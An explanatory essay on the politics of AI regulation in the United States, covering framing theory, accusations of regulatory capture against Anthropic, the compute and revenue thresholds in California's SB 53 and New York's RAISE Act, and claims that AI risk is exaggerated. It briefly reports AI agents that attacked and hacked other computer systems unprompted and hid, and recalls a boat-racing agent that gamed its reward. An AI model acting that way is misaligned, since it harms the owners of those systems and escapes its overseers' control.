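# How AI developers, investors, safety advocates and populists describe one another in the politics of AI

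## Political framing and the parties to the dispute over AI

Artificial intelligence became a contested subject in American politics between 2024 and 2026. Legislators in California and New York wrote safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The White House and much of the technology industry tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and both sides raised large sums to spend on elections. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for more government oversight of their industry. President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy," according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

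Like Trump in his reply, the parties to the dispute spend much of their effort explaining why their opponents hold the views they do. Investors describe safety warnings as an attempt to win favorable regulation, other critics describe the same warnings as advertising, and people who want rules say the industry is spending money to avoid them. These explanations are themselves political messages, and communication scholars have terms for analyzing such messages.

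### What a frame does

*Framing* (Entman 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular reading of the issue. According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment, and recommend a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters singled out certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheist aggressors, and endorsed American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, and its omissions can matter as much as its contents.

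On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing," which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most advanced AI improves without stopping its development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer and could outrun people's ability to control it. His main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He attributes the problem to AI's growing part in building its own successors and to commercial competition that rewards haste. His moral judgment is that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, while building it too fast is "reckless." He proposes putting outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, then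 having companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government help, then attempting an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Trump and his allies responded to the same call by naming a different problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) collects their replies. Trump sees the danger as losing to China ("Whoever wins AI wins") and blames "negative forces" who, he says, bring up things that will not happen. Venture capitalists close to the administration fear instead that the dominant companies will lock in regulations that suit them. They attribute the alarm to those companies' self-interest and judge the warnings cynical. As a remedy, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies that think the frontier is moving too fast can slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do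 the same. Trump said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

Sacks treats slowing down as something each company can do alone, while Amodei assumes in his plan that much of it requires coordination, presumably because a company that slows by itself would mostly lose its place to a rival. This is a disagreement about how competition works, and a reader could investigate it without forming a view of either man's character.

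Amodei and Trump both take for granted that the United States should build very powerful AI before its rivals do. Senator Bernie Sanders does not share this assumption and wants to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) outright. Entman observed a similar pattern before the 1991 Gulf War, when American leaders argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and their argument left negotiation outside respectable discussion.

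### Hearing one frame and hearing two

Framing owes much of its fame to experiments in which each person reads only one version of a question. Entman describes the best known, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the safer program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble on saving everyone. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same program, 22 percent chose it.

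Voters usually hear more than one side of an issue. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, tested how this changes the effects of framing. They first had people rate how persuasive various arguments, or frames, were. They then gave other participants different mixtures of strong and weak frames for and against a plan to manage urban growth and a hate group's freedom to hold a rally. A strong frame heard alone moved opinion toward the side it supported. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people on average close to where they would have been with no frame at all. When people heard a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one, even when the weak one was repeated. In some cases, the weak frame pushed people away from the position it supported.

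A campaign that tests a message by itself learns little about how the message will do once opponents answer. An argument's strength also depends partly on whether the audience trusts its source, which is one reason the parties often talk about motives. Someone who cannot easily rebut a warning about AI can still weaken it by persuading people that the person giving it stands to profit.

### Position and salience

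People's position on an issue is the side they take. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Entman uses the word more narrowly, for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience. Polls on AI look very different depending on whether they measure position or salience.

Public opinion leans fairly heavily toward caution about AI. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites the NBC figure alongside a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI ranked 29th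 out of 39 issues in importance, even though it had gained more than any other.

Rogelberg wrote in June, before the September warnings, so the ranking may have changed since. Sanders told CNN after the November elections that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country," though he had been working to make it one. Either way, when most voters agree on an issue but few of them vote on it, a legislator can disappoint the majority with little risk of losing votes, and organized groups with money have more influence.

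### The parties and what they want from law

Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would generally prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, but they disagree about what it should contain, and Anthropic asks for the most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of AI development more generally. He rejected a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable." In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In 2025, Microsoft and Meta had lobbied for a long ban on state regulation.

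OpenAI is harder to place. It resisted SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the calls for more oversight, but its president, Greg Brockman, is a founding donor to the main political fund opposing advocates of AI regulation.

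Brockman's partner in that fund is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in OpenAI. Such investors want few legal duties on developers, and they want Congress to stop the states from adding more. This position is fairly natural for investors with stakes in many young companies, since a rule that a large company can absorb may be a serious expense for a start-up. It also puts the firm at odds with what OpenAI's Altman was asking for in September.

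Safety advocates want rules or limits on advanced AI mainly because of severe or catastrophic risk. SB 1047 was close to what they want. It would have required developers of large models, and the companies that rent them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them, according to the veto message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control. The bill's sponsors, who included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), thanked the governor and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation."

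AI-ethics critics prioritize present harms and corporate power, and many distrust talk of catastrophe. They want the law to address harms from systems already in use, including biased decisions, surveillance and training on artists' work without consent. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that safety researchers often treat such topics as marginal to their field or outside it. They argue that this boundary is arbitrary, because both groups are trying to reduce harm from AI, and that political conversations about AI safety should include both. That seems right in principle, but the two concerns can still compete in legislatures. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill singled out large models regardless of whether they worked in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes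 AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). An ethics critic who wanted a stricter law might have made the same complaint.

Populists describe politics as a struggle between an honest people and a self-serving elite, and AI has given those on the left and right a common opponent. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the incident Amodei cites, in which the company's AI, acting on its own, hacked into another AI company. That month, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the Trump ally and broadcaster, were both on the program of a Washington AI conference.

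The White House wants to build faster, regulate less and beat China. Trump can veto what Congress passes, so this preference limits every other party's plans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the veto to push a Congress with an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation toward lighter rules. The administration has supported some safety measures. Amodei credits it with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents and an accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Not all Republicans follow the president. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

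### Preemption, super PACs and the main events

Federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, comes up throughout the dispute. Congress may replace those laws with national standards or with nothing. In 2025 Republicans tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax bill, with support from Sacks and large technology companies. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). A more modest bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed three years of preemption alongside a federal framework. A safety group still objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Supporters see preemption as replacing many sets of rules with one, while opponents see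 it as canceling existing state laws when Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First Action. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to politicians who are not in the race that they will become targets if they lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input. Rogelberg thinks a slow Congress favors Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favors Anthropic's side. That may be only half right, since a slow Congress also leaves the state laws in place.

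| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate strips the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the tax bill |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties |
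| September 12, 2026 | Amodei calls for pacing; other leading developers voice support |
| November 3, 2026 | Midterm elections |
| November 30, 2026 | Amodei outlines federal legislation |

### Truth, motive and gain

People arguing about AI policy often mix up three questions that need different evidence: whether a claim is true, why the speaker makes it, and who gains if people believe it. Amodei, for example, claims that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Tests of the models, investigations of incidents and measurements of the speed of research would help show whether he is right. Evidence of his motive would include what he wrote before he had a company to protect and what that company has given up since. An economist could estimate who gains by calculating what his proposed rules would cost each firm, without knowing his motive.

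People often confuse the question of who benefits from an AI proposal with the questions of why someone supports it and whether the risks behind it are real. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A critic can fairly cite that as evidence about who benefits, but it is weak evidence about his motive, because anyone who needed competitors' consent would offer them the same reassurance. It has no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year, which is one of his fears.

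Motive still matters, though. Developers know things about their unreleased models that outsiders cannot check, and a listener who has to rely on someone's word is right to ask what that person stands to gain. The speaker's motive should matter less as independent evidence comes in, which is one argument for putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Everyone's motives deserve the same scrutiny, since investors profit if the public disbelieves the warnings, safety groups raise money when the public believes them, and a senator can win votes by attacking the companies.

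Sacks has challenged the developers to slow themselves down, but their response would not necessarily show whether they believe their own warnings. A company that declined to slow down alone might be insincere, or it might sincerely believe that stopping by itself would only change who is in front.

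## The claim that safety warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve a special interest, usually the regulated industry, instead of the public. David Sacks and other investors close to the Trump administration argue that developers who warn about AI are seeking regulatory capture. Their argument is based on established economic theory, and some parts of the argument are stronger than others.

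### Where the idea comes from

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally gets regulation because it wants it, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026), not to protect the public, as many people had assumed. On this view, politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes and money from firms. Firms may want subsidies, help with fixing prices, barriers against new competitors, or limits on substitute products. In Stigler's example, butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Producers often succeed because each has a lot at stake, while the cost to any one member of the public is too small to organize against.

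Dickinson, a law professor, expects large technology companies to shape the AI rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave most harms from AI to the courts, which would apply long-standing general laws on matters such as fraud and injury.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how such rules win public support. Baptists backed laws against Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave the laws a public justification, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when legal shops were closed. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Because the Baptists are sincere, Yandle's theory does not require anyone to be lying about the danger.

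A company can capture policy by writing rules that its rivals find hard to meet. It can also block or weaken rules that would cost it money, or become the source of the information on which regulators depend. Sacks accuses Anthropic of writing the rules, but specialists seem to worry more about blocking. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main concerns were a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favors some goals too heavily. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials take up, as a channel for industry influence. In 13 they identified advocacy, and in ten the capture of academic research. A company that talks constantly about catastrophe could be setting the agenda, so the interviews also give Sacks some support.

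Capture through information seems especially plausible for AI, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical material. But developers can also brief officials privately or choose which test results to release.

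Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule that matches one group's preferences has not necessarily been captured by that group. Under the standard Carpenter sets in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), an accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to plausibly cause it. People who allege regulatory capture in arguments about AI rarely meet this standard.

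### The exchange of October 2025

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief Jack Clark published a talk called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark 2025). Clark compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. But when people turn the light on AI, he writes, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He says he is "deeply afraid" because developers are growing powerful systems they do not fully understand and because he can see those systems starting to help design their successors.

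The essay's policy requests are mild by comparison. Clark wants developers to listen to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders, and he wants the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He does not ask for licenses or endorse a particular bill. A suspicious reader could still quote his prediction of a crisis and his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things."

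Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, October 14, 2025).

Clark found the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced a national standard. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

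The argument soon widened to include the political views of AI models. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks responded by dismissing Hoffman as a funder of Trump's opponents and said that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states." A plan to impose political views on AI models is quite different from a plan to burden start-ups, and evidence for one would do little to establish the other.

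On October 21 Anthropic's chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them "makes no sense for us." He added that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

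404 Media wrote that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks about the company's self-interest, but that the argument would be more convincing from someone else. It noted that Sacks and Elon Musk had found a better way to influence regulation in favor of their own companies and investments, by working directly for the president.

### The argument as Sacks makes it now

Sacks made his argument more precisely after Amodei outlined federal legislation on November 30, 2026. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He added that this was especially true when a lab's product is a single family of models. He wrote that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building for themselves.

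The full argument, from the cost of the rules to the credibility of the warnings, runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of complying with safety rules is largely fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
2. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small firm.
3. A large developer that asks for safety rules therefore gains from them.
4. That gain explains why it asks.
5. People should therefore discount its warnings.

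Besides questioning the motives behind safety warnings, Sacks suggested in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

### How much small developers would pay

Some compliance costs are close to fixed. A developer has to hire lawyers, write a safety plan and set up a way to report incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Testing costs depend more on the number of models. Sacks is probably referring to this when he mentions custom models, since a business with fifty of them could face fifty rounds of tests if a law covered them all. But if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei proposes, the companies with the most revenue depending on their next model would lose the most.

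A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 10 percent for a company that takes in $20 million. The smaller company might reasonably decide to stop training models.

However, the example assumes that both companies have the same legal duties, and under SB 53 they do not. The California statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties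 of up to $1 million per violation.

Amodei slightly overstates the exemption. A company below the revenue line that trains a model above the compute line has much lighter duties, but it still has to publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

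The same assumed cost of $2 million looks like this once the thresholds apply:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Full duties if it trains a model above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | $20 million | 10% | No |
| Company at the revenue line | $500 million | 0.4% | Only above the line |
| Large company in the example | $5 billion | 0.04% | Yes |
| Anthropic, annualized, October 2025 | $7 billion | 0.03% | Yes |

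No company with full duties would pay more than about 0.4 percent of its revenue. The start-up in the example would also struggle to reach the compute line. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or seven times the start-up's annual revenue. A company that can raise that much from investors can probably afford to publish a report.

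Some unfairness remains, because a company just over the revenue threshold would bear about 14 times Anthropic's burden relative to its size. Under New York's original test, $2 million would have been at most 2 percent of what a covered developer had spent on training. That test would also have covered a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which a revenue test exempts from the full duties.

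Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound economics, but it is fairly weak when applied to SB 53, the law at the center of his 2025 dispute with Anthropic.

### The trouble with compute thresholds

Sacks's objection to Anthropic's later federal proposal is stronger. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, a tenth of California's threshold. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He raised the issue again on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives the basis for his complaint, that leading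 models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed cutoff.

At the chip prices assumed above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Many venture-funded start-ups could pay that, and more will be able to as computing gets cheaper. Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue floor like California's would remove most of the problem for start-ups.

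On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. California's definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out most of the year's Claude models, even though the legislature had companies like Anthropic in mind. This also weakens Sacks's comparison, at least for Anthropic, because most of those models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff, and some may fall below it.

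According to Kaplan's figures, a law that uses a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of the most capable models, which could be an innocent reason for Anthropic to choose a lower one. The lower threshold would also cover more small competitors. A company might choose it out of concern about either safety or competition, so the choice is very weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

Legislators cannot solve this by choosing a different computing threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and any fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the law covers everything a frontier firm builds and how it operates. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly ones that people can download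 and customize until few safeguards remain. If those worries are justified, exempting small developers could leave some dangerous models unregulated.

Kaplan's disclosure also shows how outsiders depend on the industry for information. They were debating where to set a compute threshold using estimates that the company knew were too high.

### Whether the advocate gains

A rule protects a company from competition only if it holds back current or potential competitors. SB 53 gives Anthropic little of this protection, because its strongest competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, can afford to comply as easily as it can.

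Amodei's reply that start-ups are his customers is persuasive for companies that build their products on Claude, but it does not cover businesses that adapt a small model of their own instead of paying for Claude. In Stigler's terms, Anthropic sells butter, the first group bakes bread and the second makes margarine. Sacks's remark about small custom models concerns the second group, and there Anthropic does have a commercial interest in broad rules, whatever its reasons for proposing them.

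The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and that OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it." If safety rules benefited large developers so much, more of them should have wanted the bill. Ball, who opposes a centralized government regulator for AI, writes that technology companies more broadly have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He thinks they have more often turned existing rules to their advantage, citing how Amazon carefully worked around antitrust law.

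That record is less reassuring than it was when Ball wrote in 2025. According to VandeHei and Allen, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favor of limits on AI on November 30, 2026, within hours of Amodei's essay, and Microsoft's AI chief said the same week that there was no way forward without regulation. This change of position could mean either that large developers now see an advantage in rules or that they have become more frightened after a year in which their agents repeatedly broke into other people's systems.

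A company that wanted a friendly regulator would also be taking a risk. Ball points out that doctors, lawyers, educators and media companies all have reasons to slow down AI that competes with them, and together they are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central AI agency would give them a single place to apply pressure, and they might capture it before the AI companies did.

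### Whether the gain explains the advocacy

The best evidence against a purely commercial motive is that Anthropic's founders held these views before they started the company in 2021. Clark recalls a blog post that he and Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016 about an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting certain targets, so it circled through the same ones forever instead of finishing the race. Amodei said at the time that he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem." He also dates his own work on AI risk to 2016.

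This evidence has limits. It shows that the founders did not invent their fears to protect Anthropic's revenue, but sincere people can still prefer the version of a rule that suits their employer. Evidence about particular rules is more useful for that reason. In California, Anthropic helped design the exemption for smaller companies, which would be a strange choice for a firm that wanted to burden them. (The exemption may also have made the bill easier to pass.)

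The leaked federal draft looks worse for the company, though the most serious criticism came from safety advocates. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do, but would not be required to consider the harm of allowing it. The draft would also preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

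Hashim thinks that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns, and that the company is trying to protect itself from a hostile administration. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a less dramatic account, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company eventually wants in law. He also conceded that the preemption language was imprecise and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because a company that circulates a bill is normally showing lawmakers what it would accept.

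This is a reasonable case for capture, but for the kind in which industry gets weak rules, which worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. It fits poorly with Sacks's accusation about the same document. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If so, complying would be cheap, and the rules would do little to keep new companies out. A bill can be both too broad and too weak, but the weaker it is, the less its breadth would burden companies.

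### What the argument can support

The premises about cost, gain and motive could all be true even if AI were dangerous, so the argument is better for judging how far to trust a warning than for showing that AI is safe. How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 69 percent. A company that profits from alarm might also warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, but 80 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate only to about 22 percent.

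If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should keep the original estimate of 20 percent. Proof of a selfish motive can remove the listener's reason to raise that estimate, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety.

Suspicion about the motives behind safety warnings is also a good reason to read proposed rules closely. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety regulation runs a serious risk of capture, and that this is a reason to be cautious about adopting it. The journalist Timothy Noah (2026), by contrast, calls Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed" in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Sacks and Noah agree that developers should not write their own rules, but Sacks concludes that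 the country needs fewer rules, while Noah wants someone else to write them.

Capture theory does not settle this disagreement, since an industry can gain as much from the absence of a rule as from a rule in its favor. It does suggest what to look for in a bill, such as who can change the rules later. SB 53 directs a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates to the legislature. Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

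## The claims that AI risk is exaggerated, a sales pitch or a distraction

Regulatory capture is one reason people give for discounting warnings about AI. Some say the danger is exaggerated. Others say that the warnings advertise the product, that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now, or that safety groups are a network funded by a few donors.

Critics often make several of these claims at once. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) Anthropic's marketing department. He also says the company's proposals would shut out small competitors, and he traces calls for a pause to people who want to license every new technology. Yet he concedes that swarms of AI agents that can write exploits and hide are a real security problem. Trent is not contradicting himself, because a company can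 use a real danger to market itself, but his concession is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is imaginary.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would make it true | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is exaggerated | Investors, White House officials, some academics | Catastrophe is less likely, or would be less severe, than the warnings state | The warnings are wrong, whatever the motive |
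| Warnings are advertising | Investors, rival developers, critics of the industry | Warnings attract customers or investment, and companies give them for that reason | A company's word is weak evidence of danger |
| Talk of catastrophe is a distraction | AI-ethics critics | Present harms would get more attention without it | The talk has a cost, even if the danger is real |
| Safety groups are a donor network | Developers, investors | A few donors supply most of the money and shape what the groups say | Agreement among the groups counts for less |

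### "Doomers" and the size of the risk

"Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. It is related to "p(doom)," slang for a person's estimate of how likely that is. People use the label for very different views. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat extinction as nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to Trent. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Showing that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident does not rebut the concerns of someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent.

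People who use the label do not always deny the risk. Mowshowitz's *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* reviews an episode of *All-In*, the podcast David Sacks co-hosts. Mowshowitz found that the hosts attacked nearly everyone who worries about AI killing people, while repeatedly agreeing that existential risk is real.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure while their engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, he suggests the risk in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. Even if Hubinger's 10 percent estimate were ten times too high, a 1 percent risk would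 still be 100,000 times Price's limit.

An obvious objection is that this principle would let anyone stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle seems right for deciding what to investigate but less useful for choosing a policy. Trump and his allies think that slowing down could also end in disaster if China gets ahead, and by the same principle we should take that risk seriously too.

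In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues more directly that the risk is exaggerated. He wrote in November 2025 that none of the steps toward a superintelligent catastrophe had occurred. He said that no system had kept improving itself without people, that human researchers had made every major advance in design, and that performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without sudden acceleration. He also compared a large increase in research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. That comparison is weak because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

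Much of the rest of El Louadi's argument is now out of date. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI estimated in November that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March. El Louadi can still fairly say that nobody has seen fully autonomous self-improvement, since people supervise this work, but he can no longer say that models contribute little to building their successors.

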